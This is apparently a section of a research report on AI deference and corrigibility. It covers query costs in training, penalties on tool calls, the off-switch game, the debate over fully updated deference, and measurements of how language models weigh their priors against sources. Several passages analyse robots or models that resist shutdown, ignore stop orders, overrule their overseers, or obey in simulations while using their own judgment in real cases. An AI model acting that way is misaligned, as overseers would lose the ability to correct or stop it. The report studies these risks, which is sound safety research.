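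In truth-scored training, a query is worth nothing to a model that is certain of the truth. For a less certain model, its value is the entropy of the shown answer minus the entropy of the trainers' alterations. If there are two plans, the model is 95% sure, and trainers alter a tenth of the answers, the value is 0.405 − 0.325 = 0.080 nats. The query would therefore be worth making at a cost of 0.06 nats, although it was worth nothing under 0-1 loss.

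### Queries that help with later choices

The thresholds above treat each choice separately, but a model can also store an answer and reuse it. Suppose the heating model faces the same two plans in the same building every winter, and the same plan is always better. The model gives plan A a 95% probability of being better, and the oracle is always accurate. A query that costs 0.06 saves only 0.05 in the first winter, but it saves 0.10 over two winters. The model should therefore query in the first winter and reuse the answer every winter after that.

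*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a more general version in which an agent receives a reward for each action but must pay a fee to see it. An optimal agent pays when the expected value of the observation, including its use in later choices, exceeds the fee. When the agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If observing isn't worth the fee now, it won't be worth it at the next step either, because the agent has no new information and fewer choices left to improve.

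An agent that values observations one at a time will stop observing too early, because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimated how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice, and compared their total cost with the expected loss from settling on an option immediately. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent plans how its own beliefs will change.

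Krueger and colleagues also tested agents in small simulated worlds, with query fees of 1 and 10. In one world, every route had to pass through a long corridor, so knowing the rewards there could not affect any decision. The algorithms that estimated the value of each observation did better because they didn't query those rewards. In another world, an agent that never queried did remarkably well at the higher fee. Krueger and colleagues think this was because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic. They describe the experiments as preliminary.

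Asking early and then stopping is a problem for trainers who want a model to keep using the oracle. Truth-scored training with a query cost encourages this pattern, because each true answer the model remembers makes later queries less useful. Answer-scored training with unpredictable alterations does not encourage it, because the model can't predict from past answers whether the trainers will alter the next one.

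### Learning to buy advice

Learned policies become more selective as information gets more expensive. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) extended learning to defer by letting the system also buy information for the expert it chooses. The system must choose both the expert and the information source before seeing the information. They prove that a source is worth buying exactly when it is expected to reduce the expert's loss by more than its fee.

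One of their experiments used card transactions, half of them fraudulent. The experts were three prediction models, and the system could buy up to four increasingly detailed sets of information about the customer and device. The base fees ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, compared with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction. The researchers multiplied these fees by different factors and trained the system at each fee level.

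| Fee multiplier | Cases with purchased advice | Prediction error | Total loss, including fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36.17% | 21.3% | 0.256 |
| 1 | 7.81% | 22.7% | 0.266 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 23.7% | 0.266 |
| 5 | 0% | 23.6% | 0.266 |

As the fee multiplier rose from 0.2 to 2, purchases almost disappeared, but the error rate rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Most of the purchases were therefore worth making only because the fees were low. Advice mattered more in a second experiment, where the experts judged factual claims and the system could buy passages of supporting text. Free advice lowered the total loss from 0.627 to 0.555. At ten times the base fees, the loss was 0.619, so most of the benefit was lost.

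Montreuil and colleagues also show that a reasonable-looking training objective can teach the wrong policy. Suppose one expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But an objective that multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice can favour the second expert, because it counts the first expert's high cost with advice even though the system wouldn't request that advice. A query that the model would never make could distort its training in the same way.

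Learning when to ask is harder if conditions change after training. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) let a "novice" agent hand control to an expert at any step, with a penalty for doing so. The novice had mastered its training tasks without interacting with the expert, and then faced unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested 23 ways of learning when to hand over, in 19 simulated environments, and trained more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all performed well below a near-optimal policy trained directly on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simple kinds of policy these methods considered.

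### Charging language models for tool calls

A similar choice arises for language models that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. A tool call takes time and money, and the model may be able to answer correctly without it. Several groups have used reinforcement learning rewards that penalize tool calls, and these rewards resemble a truth-scored loss with a query cost.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, scaled the charge to the difficulty of each question. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and the difficulty d is the share that fail. An attempt's reward is multiplied by

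d + (1 − d) exp(−β(n − n_min)),

where n is the number of calls in the attempt, n_min is the lowest number in any correct attempt, and β sets the size of the charge. If three quarters of the attempts fail, extra calls can remove at most a quarter of the reward. If every attempt succeeds, they can remove nearly all of it. At least two of the 16 attempts must use no tools, and these attempts incur no charge.

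The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The knowledge questions require several pieces of information and are scored by the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. GRPO and Reinforce++ are general reinforcement learning methods, while ToolStar, ARPO and AEPO are designed for models that use tools.

| Training method | Maths accuracy | Calls per maths question | Knowledge score | Calls per knowledge question |
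|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.2% | 0.96 | 35.5% | 2.87 |
| Reinforce++ | 61.0% | 1.12 | 33.6% | 2.03 |
| ToolStar | 59.4% | 1.32 | 27.6% | 4.27 |
| ARPO | 62.8% | 1.05 | 31.6% | 2.05 |
| AEPO | 62.2% | 1.10 | 34.6% | 4.52 |
| Chen and colleagues | 63.5% | 0.99 | 41.2% | 2.08 |

On knowledge questions, the new method made 28% fewer calls than GRPO and answered more questions correctly. On maths, it made about as many calls as GRPO. The higher scores can't be attributed entirely to the penalty on calls, because the method also changes how much the model learns from each word it writes. In the other rows, making more calls didn't reliably lead to better answers.

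*SAAS* (2026) argues that penalizing every search equally is too crude, because it can discourage necessary searches. Its method penalizes all searches on questions the model can answer from memory. On other questions, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer.

In principle, a flat penalty should not have this problem. Under the truth-scored threshold, a model that incurs the same penalty c for every query still asks when it is unsure and stops when it is confident. A flat penalty suppresses useful calls only if it exceeds their value or if training fails to find the best policy. Chen and colleagues give a plausible reason why training might fail. Ordinary training produces very few attempts without tools, so it provides little evidence about which questions the model could have answered alone, and training needs that evidence to learn the value of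 a call.

The results for one widely cited method, OTC, are mixed. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC as training models to make fewer redundant calls without reducing correctness. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently lowered accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in one case by 14.2%. AdaTIR's own method, which also adjusts for difficulty, raised accuracy on a set of competition math problems by 6.6 percentage points over its baseline and cut calls by 44.4%. AdaTIR's comparison with OTC is not quite fair, since OTC's models could make up to three calls per question and AdaTIR's only one.

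*CARE-PO* (2026) points out two further problems. GRPO trains a model on differences in reward between attempts at the same question. A penalty for calls can make those rewards equal, and then the model has nothing to learn from. OTC compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt, and that minimum shifts as the model changes.

Tool use can collapse even under standard reinforcement learning. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use tools on images, and calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps. The paper interprets this as the model learning to call tools only when they help. But calls would also fall if the model had mostly stopped using its tools, whether or not they helped, so the number of calls can't distinguish the two explanations. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that tool use fell towards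 zero while accuracy rose, yet removing the tools from the start lowered final accuracy. The tools seem to have helped the model learn, even though it hardly used them afterwards. This resembles the agents that query early and then stop.

The same paper also rewarded the model for using tools, which amounts to a negative query cost. Tool use rose to 100%, but accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning rose only modestly, to 59.9%. Rewarding queries can make a model consult its oracle on every question, but it doesn't reward the model for using the answers.

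## How deference changes when the prior improves or the perturbations stop

The thresholds above are for a fixed prior accuracy q and perturbation rate ε. In practice, q rises as the model learns, and trainers will probably stop altering answers once people rely on the model. In truth-scored training, querying the oracle is no longer worthwhile once the prior is good enough, and a well-known model of human oversight shows how quickly this can happen.

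### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain about her preferences. The robot is considering an action whose utility to her, U, is unknown to it. It has three options: act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once.

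A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is not negative. A robot that waits therefore receives the larger of U and 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem. In this report's terms, the person is an oracle that never errs, and the true utility determines the robot's score.

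Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting follows in four steps.

1. Acting at once is worth μ on average and switching off is worth 0, so acting is the better of these two.
2. Waiting changes the outcome only if U is negative, because the person then replaces U with 0. The gain is the average of the harm she prevents, counting cases without harm as zero.
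3. Write U as μ + σz, where z has a standard normal distribution. U is negative when z is below −μ/σ.
4. Averaged over that range, the μ term contributes μΦ(−μ/σ) and the σz term contributes −σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Reversing the sign of the sum gives the gain:

σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ).

The table shows this gain for μ = 1.

| σ | Probability that the action is harmful | Average harm if it is | Gain from waiting |
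|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain from waiting by a factor of about 20, because harmful actions become both rarer and milder. If waiting lowers the payoff by 0.01, the robot should wait when σ is above about 0.58 and act at once when it is below.

The original game has no such cost. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free feedback as one of three assumptions behind the result, along with a rational person and a game played only once, and argues that small changes to them can end deference. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot infers a person's goals from her behaviour.)

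Human error can end deference too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They show that a robot certain of U should wait only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

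In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) calculates how unreliable an owner's answer can be before her robot does better to book a hotel for her without asking. The robot's prior over the booking's utility is uniform from −10 to 90, which implies a 90% chance that she wants it. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and waiting for a reliable answer has an expected utility of 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, booking without asking is better once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

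Under 0-1 loss, a model that is 90% sure should follow the oracle until the oracle's error rate ε reaches 10%. Neth's robot stops deferring at a much lower error rate because a mistaken refusal loses a booking worth 45 on average, while a mistaken approval loses only 5. When the two kinds of mistake have different losses, the decision to defer therefore depends on those losses as well as on the oracle's error rate and the model's confidence.

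Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. In this game, a robot that asks has to obey. If it could hear the answer and then decide for itself, asking would never lower its expected utility, but it might ignore the answer. At an ε of 2%, a refusal is right about 84% of the time, yet the robot would still book, because the booking's expected utility after a refusal is about 2.8.

Designers could keep a robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

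### The price of obedience

If a person gives many orders, a model can learn enough from them to outperform her. Suppose the same one of two heating plans is better every winter, the model starts with no preference, and the person names the better plan 80% of the time, with independent errors. A model that always obeys is wrong in 20% of winters. One that follows the majority of her orders so far is wrong about 10% of the time in the third winter and 6% in the fifth. In the third winter, it disobeys her 16% of the time. Eventually it almost always picks the better plan, so it obeys her only when she is right, which is about 80% of the time.

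*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. It defines a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot earns compared with following every order. If the robot infers the person's preferences by Bayes' rule, this advantage is never negative on average, and the robot should obey every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The more error-prone the person is, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but the robot takes longer to reach it because the person's orders are less informative.

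These results assume that the robot has the right model of what the person cares about. Suppose she never errs, and orders plan A in dry winters and plan B in damp ones to prevent mould. If a quarter of winters are damp and the robot's model doesn't include humidity, the robot will conclude that she prefers A and gets a quarter of her orders wrong. It will then overrule her in every damp winter, and its advantage will be −0.25.

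Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions, each described by ten features. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from their autonomy. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

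Their simulations also included a safeguard. The robot obeyed the first ten orders whether or not it agreed with them, and checked how often its model fit them. If the fit was poor, the robot concluded that its model was missing something and obeyed from then on. This protected robots with missing features without making the others perform worse.

The test can fail if the robot's mistake also affects how it reads the orders. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The person always orders the good action, and the robot sees her choosing the single action it expects, so it passes the test. It then performs the bad action indefinitely.

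### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made this possibility central to an objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

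Suppose the robot has two equally likely theories of what people want. Each calls for a different plan, worth 1 if its theory is right and 0 otherwise. Guessing is worth 0.5. Letting people switch the robot off and do the job themselves is worth, say, 0.7. But if the robot stays on, finds out which theory is right and carries out its plan, it gets 1 minus the value lost in finding out. It should therefore resist being switched off whenever that loss is less than 0.3.

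If one of the two theories is true, people end up with what they wanted, but both could be false. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that relays a debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, illustrates this danger with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of the colour. Once it has learned their favourite colour, it has no reason to obey them.

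Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, defends assistance games, in which a machine tries to maximize a person's utility function while still learning what it is. He argues that the paperclip example relies on an absurd prior that gives every goal except making paperclips a probability of zero. An AI with a weaker prior would learn gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Even if its prior ruled out the true utility function but allowed one that was 0.1% off, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. Russell adds that people might also object to the AI staying on to observe, so it should ask about that too unless observing is certain to be harmless.

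Yudkowsky replies that an AI will stop learning when gathering more evidence isn't worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule that people can currently state to settle on values far from human ones. Even a perfect rule wouldn't produce an AI that accepted correction, although the AI wouldn't need any. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

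The formula for the gain from waiting depends only on the robot's own μ and σ, so the gain shrinks just as fast when the robot is learning something false. This supports one of Yudkowsky's points. Suppose a heating plan has a true utility of −1, but its description omits a harm, so people rate it 1 on average. The robot starts with μ = 1 and σ = 1, and treats each rating as the true utility plus noise with a variance of 1. If the first three ratings average 1, σ falls to 0.5. The robot is now 98% sure the plan is good and calculates a gain of 0.004 from waiting for a possible veto, although a veto from someone who noticed the omission would be worth 1.

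Russell's figure of 99.9% is reassuring only if small errors in the utility function stay small when an AI searches for the best plan, and such searches tend to favour plans that a proxy overrates. Uncertainty can still produce deference while the robot has a lot to learn from people, but it can't be relied on to catch errors in the prior or in how the robot interprets evidence. Neth similarly argues that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, and that specifying the right prior may be equally hard.

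Carey shows how a fault of this kind can defeat an off switch. In one example, the AI has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, it ignores an order to stop and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, when the best possible result is 2. Hard-coding the AI to stop when told lets the person achieve an expected value of 0.9, unless the AI can find a way around the switch. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the AI has no incentive to remove.

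The debate also covered whether anyone could build an assistance game with modern machine learning. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a later system, AssistanceZero, as the first scalable approach to solving such games. AssistanceZero assisted effectively in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This weakens the objection that assistance games are impractical to build, but doesn't address the objection that the prior may be wrong.

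### When the person and the robot know different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

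| Operating system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, even though the person is rational and both want the same thing.

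Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less, and so can giving the AI less information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the AI stops asking about one type of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. This happens partly because, by asking, the AI tells the person something about what it has seen, and the most useful thing to tell her can change with what she already knows. However, if the AI's observations add nothing to hers, always deferring is among the best policies.

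A person may also approve a bad plan because she doesn't realize why the AI is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects that a shelf is about to collapse. Its operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Retrieving the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects +49 and would approve. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

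If the human and the robot both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the retrieval when asked. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 on average, and shows how the human could learn it over repeated rounds. A human oracle's reliability therefore depends partly on what she infers from being asked, and training with random queries could teach her to infer nothing.

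### When the oracle's error rate changes

If the model's policy is fixed when training ends, the best policy at the training perturbation rate may be a poor one for the oracle the model queries afterward. The table compares the share of wrong choices under two policies for a model that chooses between two plans and can query the oracle without penalty. Trainers fitted the truth-scored policy at an ε of 0.1, so it follows a contradicting oracle only if q is below 0.9. The answer-scored policy always copies the oracle's answer.

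| Prior accuracy | Oracle's error rate after training | Truth-scored policy | Answer-scored policy | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

When the alterations stop and the oracle becomes exact, the truth-scored policy with a prior accuracy of 0.95 still overrules it and loses 0.05 in accuracy. The loss is greatest, at nearly 0.1, when prior accuracy is just above the threshold. Below the threshold, the policy chooses correctly but still reports too little confidence.

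The answer-scored policy has the opposite weakness. It benefits fully from an exact oracle but keeps copying one that has become less reliable than the prior. At an error rate of 0.3, the model with a q of 0.95 makes 25 percentage points fewer correct choices by copying than by following its prior. Copying is the better fixed policy for that model when the oracle's real error rate is below 5%.

Milli and colleagues prove a related result about robots that misjudge how error-prone a person is. If a robot weighs her orders against a prior, this misjudgment can change its actions, because the assumed error rate determines how much weight her orders get. A robot that uses only her orders, through maximum likelihood, chooses the same actions whatever error rate it assumes. In the example of repeated winters, the majority of her orders is the same whether the model thinks she is right 80% or 95%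 of the time. Leaving out the prior reduces accuracy somewhat but prevents mistakes caused by misjudging her error rate.

### Estimating the new error rate

A model whose weights no longer change could still adjust its trust in the oracle if it finds out after each choice whether the oracle was right. Whether it should do so depends on what happened in training. If ε was 0.1 in every training episode, ten correct answers in a row don't change the probability that the next one is correct, so an ideal model keeps its threshold at 0.9.

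Suppose instead that ε was 0 in half of the episodes and 0.2 in the rest, for the same average. At the start of an episode, a model with a q of 0.95 should keep its own answer when the oracle contradicts it. After five correct answers in a row, the oracle's expected error rate falls just below 5%, and the model should start following the oracle. A single wrong answer would show that the episode has perturbations. Trainers who want a truth-scored model to recognize an honest oracle should therefore vary the perturbation rate and include episodes with none.

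Without the true answers, the model again has to distinguish an unreliable oracle from its own overconfidence, and it can get this badly wrong. A model that estimates its own accuracy at 95% predicts that an exact oracle will contradict it 5% of the time. If it moves to unfamiliar buildings where it is only 60% accurate, an exact oracle will contradict it 40% of the time. If the model still assumes it is 95% accurate, it will calculate an error rate of about 39% for the oracle and ignore the oracle's answers. Milli and colleagues tested a safeguard that leads to the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, because it treats a poor fit between orders and model as a sign that the model is wrong.

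*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds that when the reward an agent observes may be corrupt, what it can learn about the true reward depends on whether it can cross-check its information. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows no cross-checking. For the heating model, a second evaluator or a record of how past winters turned out could provide the cross-check.

A model can also adapt through further training. Once the alterations stop, the two scoring rules are the same, because every shown answer is true. If queries carry no penalty, further training encourages a truth-scored model to follow the oracle more, much as further training on unaltered text reduced reliance on memory in the biography experiments. If queries are penalized, further training would encourage an answer-scored model with a strong prior to drop the habit of querying that it learned from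 the alterations. Freezing its weights would preserve the habit, as would continuing to alter a few answers. The share of answers that must be altered rises with the strength of the prior, and reaches about 5% when q is 0.99 and the penalty per query is 0.06.

A model that has already stopped querying the oracle receives no new answers, so it can't detect that the oracle's answers have improved.

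### Disagreements of another kind

Even an answer-scored model may not defer in the cases that matter, because many policies can have almost the same training loss as copying every answer. Take the earlier example of ten plans, in which the model gives plan A a probability of 80%, B 10% and J only 0.1%. If trainers always use B as the altered answer (or A when B is best), the oracle names J only 90 times in 100,000 queries. A policy that copies every answer except J therefore has a training loss just 0.0009 higher than one that copies them all. If the model's proxy later fails and J is often the best plan, that policy will reject the oracle's answer even when it correctly names J.

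Choosing wrong plans at random would raise the number of times the oracle names J to about 1,200. In answer-scored training, implausible alterations therefore help teach deference to surprising answers, the reverse of their effect in truth-scored training. Evidence from symbol tuning also suggests that trainers can't rely on transfer from milder conflicts.

Transfer can also fail between settings. Restricting alterations to simulated buildings prevents harm, but a model that can recognize a simulation might learn to copy the oracle there and use its own prior elsewhere. With a prior accuracy of 0.95 and a query penalty of 0.06, this split policy has a lower training loss than copying everywhere, because using the prior on real buildings gives an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the penalty for asking. Making the simulations hard to distinguish from real cases would remove this advantage.

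An order to stop may be even less like anything in training. A model that has learned to accept altered ratings has practised changing which plan it ranks highest, but it may never have had to abandon every plan it was considering. Trainers who want it to obey such an order should include refusals among the altered answers, especially for plans the model strongly favours.

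## Whether trained networks follow the Bayes-optimal rule

The thresholds so far describe the policy with the lowest expected loss, but training may not find it. Some researchers check this by training small networks from scratch on data they designed, so that they can compute the ideal answer exactly. Others test existing language models against an ideal based on a source's stated reliability, without knowing what the models saw in training. Every experiment uses labelled examples, a calculator, an adviser or coin tosses in place of an oracle that rates outcomes by their utility, and nearly all the questions have checkable answers.

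### A gate between memory and context

In the biography experiments, Kim and colleagues' models moved from copying to memory as their recall improved. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain this kind of shift with a simplified model that contains two predictors. One uses only the question and what training has stored, like the learned prior. The other uses only the labelled examples supplied with the question, much as a model might use an oracle's answer. A gate, α, sets the mix:

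prediction = α × (prediction from memory) + (1 − α) × (prediction from context).

The gate can have a different value for each question. It should be 1 where memory has the lower expected loss and 0 where context does. The error from memory falls as a question appears more often in training, but misleading examples keep the error from context above a certain level.

The higher this floor, the sooner a network should switch from copying to memory. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and after N appearances memory gives the right one a probability of (N + ½)/(N + 1), an estimator that Chan and colleagues analyse. If trainers alter 1% of the oracle's answers, copying has a log loss of at least 0.056, and memory does better after nine appearances, with a loss of 0.051. If they alter 10%, the loss from copying is at least 0.33, and memory does better after a single appearance. Real networks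 need far more repetition, but Kim and colleagues also found that the switch came earlier at higher perturbation rates.

Every training example is new to the network when it arrives, so the loss on it before the update is a fair test of the network's error on new data. Chan and colleagues prove that if the parts of their model learn by standard methods such as gradient descent, the average loss approaches that of the best settings in hindsight. The proof does not cover how hard it is to learn to read the context.

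Under log loss, the posterior, which combines the two sources, can do better than either one alone. The training procedure in the paper pushes the gate to 0 or 1, which selects a single source, so it would miss this gain.

Chan and colleagues also trained small transformers to sort points into ten classes, five common and five rare. Each question came with one labelled example, which belonged to the right class 90% of the time. To see whether a network used its memory or the example, they switched the labels so that memory gave the old label and the example gave the new one. When the inputs were slightly noisy, networks lost the ability to follow the example as the training set grew, and they lost it sooner for common classes. With twice as much noise, memory stayed unreliable and the networks kept following the example.

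In a last test, they fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, on eight questions about where people live, with answers such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kingston". Before fine-tuning, when a prompt said that Kaitlyn lived in the invented city of Kjheergg, the model always gave that city as the answer. Afterwards it sometimes answered Kingston instead. Bayes' rule predicts a shift in this direction, because the model had now memorized a competing answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether the shift was the right size.

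### Loss against complexity

A network may also use a strategy that doesn't have the lowest training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In one of the paper's tasks, each training sequence is drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network predicts the next ball. A memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls come from. A generalizing predictor allows for any possible urn and predicts mostly from the counts of balls drawn so far. The memorizing predictor nearly always has the lower training loss, but it is more complex because it stores every urn.

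They treat the network's prediction as an average of these two, and give the log odds on the memorizing predictor as

g × Nᵇ × ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constants g and b are fitted, with b below 1. A third fitted constant sets the weight on complexity.

For example, suppose b is 0.5, g × ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 20. The two predictors then have equal weight at 40,000 steps. The memorizing predictor's weight rises from 27% at 36,100 steps to 73% at 44,100, so the change is fairly abrupt. If the penalty ΔK doubles to 40, the crossover moves to 160,000 steps, four times as late.

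With only the three fitted constants, this formula predicted the outputs of trained transformers with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.97 on a regression task and an average agreement of 0.92 on a classification task. Wider networks, which have more parameters, memorized more readily.

A network that generalizes when memorizing would give a lower training loss is not Bayes-optimal in the sense used here. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that generalizing can still be optimal for a learner that starts with a preference for simple strategies. Copying an oracle is much simpler than remembering the best plan for thousands of buildings and weighing it against the oracle's answer. In truth-scored training, a network might therefore keep copying long after a better policy exists, especially if the buildings are varied. The evidence for this is indirect. The paper's tasks involve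 only two main strategies, and it estimates each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data, which may not match how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement.

### How rewards can spoil a good match

Small networks can come very close to the Bayes-optimal rule. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a transformer trained on an equal mix of two kinds of task had an average gap of less than 0.01 from the ideal Bayesian predictor on 1,000 test prompts.

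Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, set up a situation more like querying an oracle. They trained a small transformer on 800 artificial questions, some of which came with a hint from a named source. Only the strong source's hints were informative; the weak source's were not. After training on the ideal answers, the network matched them closely. The researchers then rewarded it equally for choosing either source's hinted answer. It began to respond substantially to the weak source too, though still less than to the strong one.

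Suppose a network earns a reward R for choosing the hinted answer and incurs a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the hinted answer's odds by exp(R/β), however reliable the source is. If R/β is 2, even a useless hint multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Answer-scored training has the same effect when it rewards agreement with the shown answer, so a network can learn to follow sources that nobody meant it to trust.

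Language models also respond to hints that should carry no weight. Guo and colleagues gave two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, questions with four options and a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should change nothing, and a hint from one that is never right should rule out the option it names. Both models gave the hinted option substantially more probability in both cases, but they responded correctly when told plainly that an option was wrong. Rewards for agreeing with users could have caused the models to favor the hinted options, but Guo and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to the models' earlier training stages.

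### How much weight language models give their own prior

Kawada and Kellis made the largest set of measurements, with more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The problems covered eight domains: multi-step arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, molecular biology, genetics and quantum mechanics. For each problem, they first recorded how probable the model found various answers unaided. They then put one of those answers in the prompt, as a tool's output or a user's statement, and measured the odds again. They describe the result as

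log odds after = w × log odds before + push from the evidence.

An ideal receiver has a w of exactly 1. The push depends on how reliable the source is and what mistakes it makes, but not on the receiver's prior, which has its own term.

Across nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer came from a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool, and it was lower for tools in every model. Gemma-4-E4B's w for tools was 0.00, so it disregarded its earlier preference between the answers. Across 51 combinations of model and domain, including logic puzzles and physics, w was between 0.13 and 0.69.

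A low w can reverse a decision. Suppose the heating model gives plan A a probability of 95%, and an oracle with a 10% perturbation rate names plan B. The ideal posterior for B is 32%, so the model should keep A. With a w of 0.4, the odds on A shrink from 19 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1 before the model accounts for the oracle's answer, and the posterior for B becomes 73%. This model would follow the oracle unless its prior for A exceeded 99.6%, although the correct threshold is 90%.

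Some discounting could be sensible if the model's unaided probabilities are too extreme. This explanation works only if the model is better calibrated after seeing the evidence than before. It also doesn't explain why w is lower for tools than for users on the same problems.

The discount also compounds. If w is 0.4 for each of two successive messages, the prior ends up with a weight of 0.16 and the first message with 0.4, so the last message counts most. Kawada and Kellis found that later messages had a stronger effect and, correspondingly, that a second message added less when it agreed with the first. An exact repeat of a message added very little, as it should.

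### Shared mistakes and the limits of trusting a source

For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis identified the model's own most common wrong answer and compared it with similar wrong answers that the model had not produced. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own usual error in 65% of trials and the other wrong answers in 6%. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their own usual errors 99% of the time and the other wrong answers about 65% of the time. All nine models accepted their own usual errors more often than the other wrong answers.

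The formula explains the effect because, as long as w is above zero, an answer that the model already finds likely needs less additional support to be chosen. An ideal receiver would show the same preference unless it had information that the source shared its mistakes. If the heating model's proxy and the person behind the oracle both overrate cheap plans, the oracle's errors will occur where the model is least likely to reject them.

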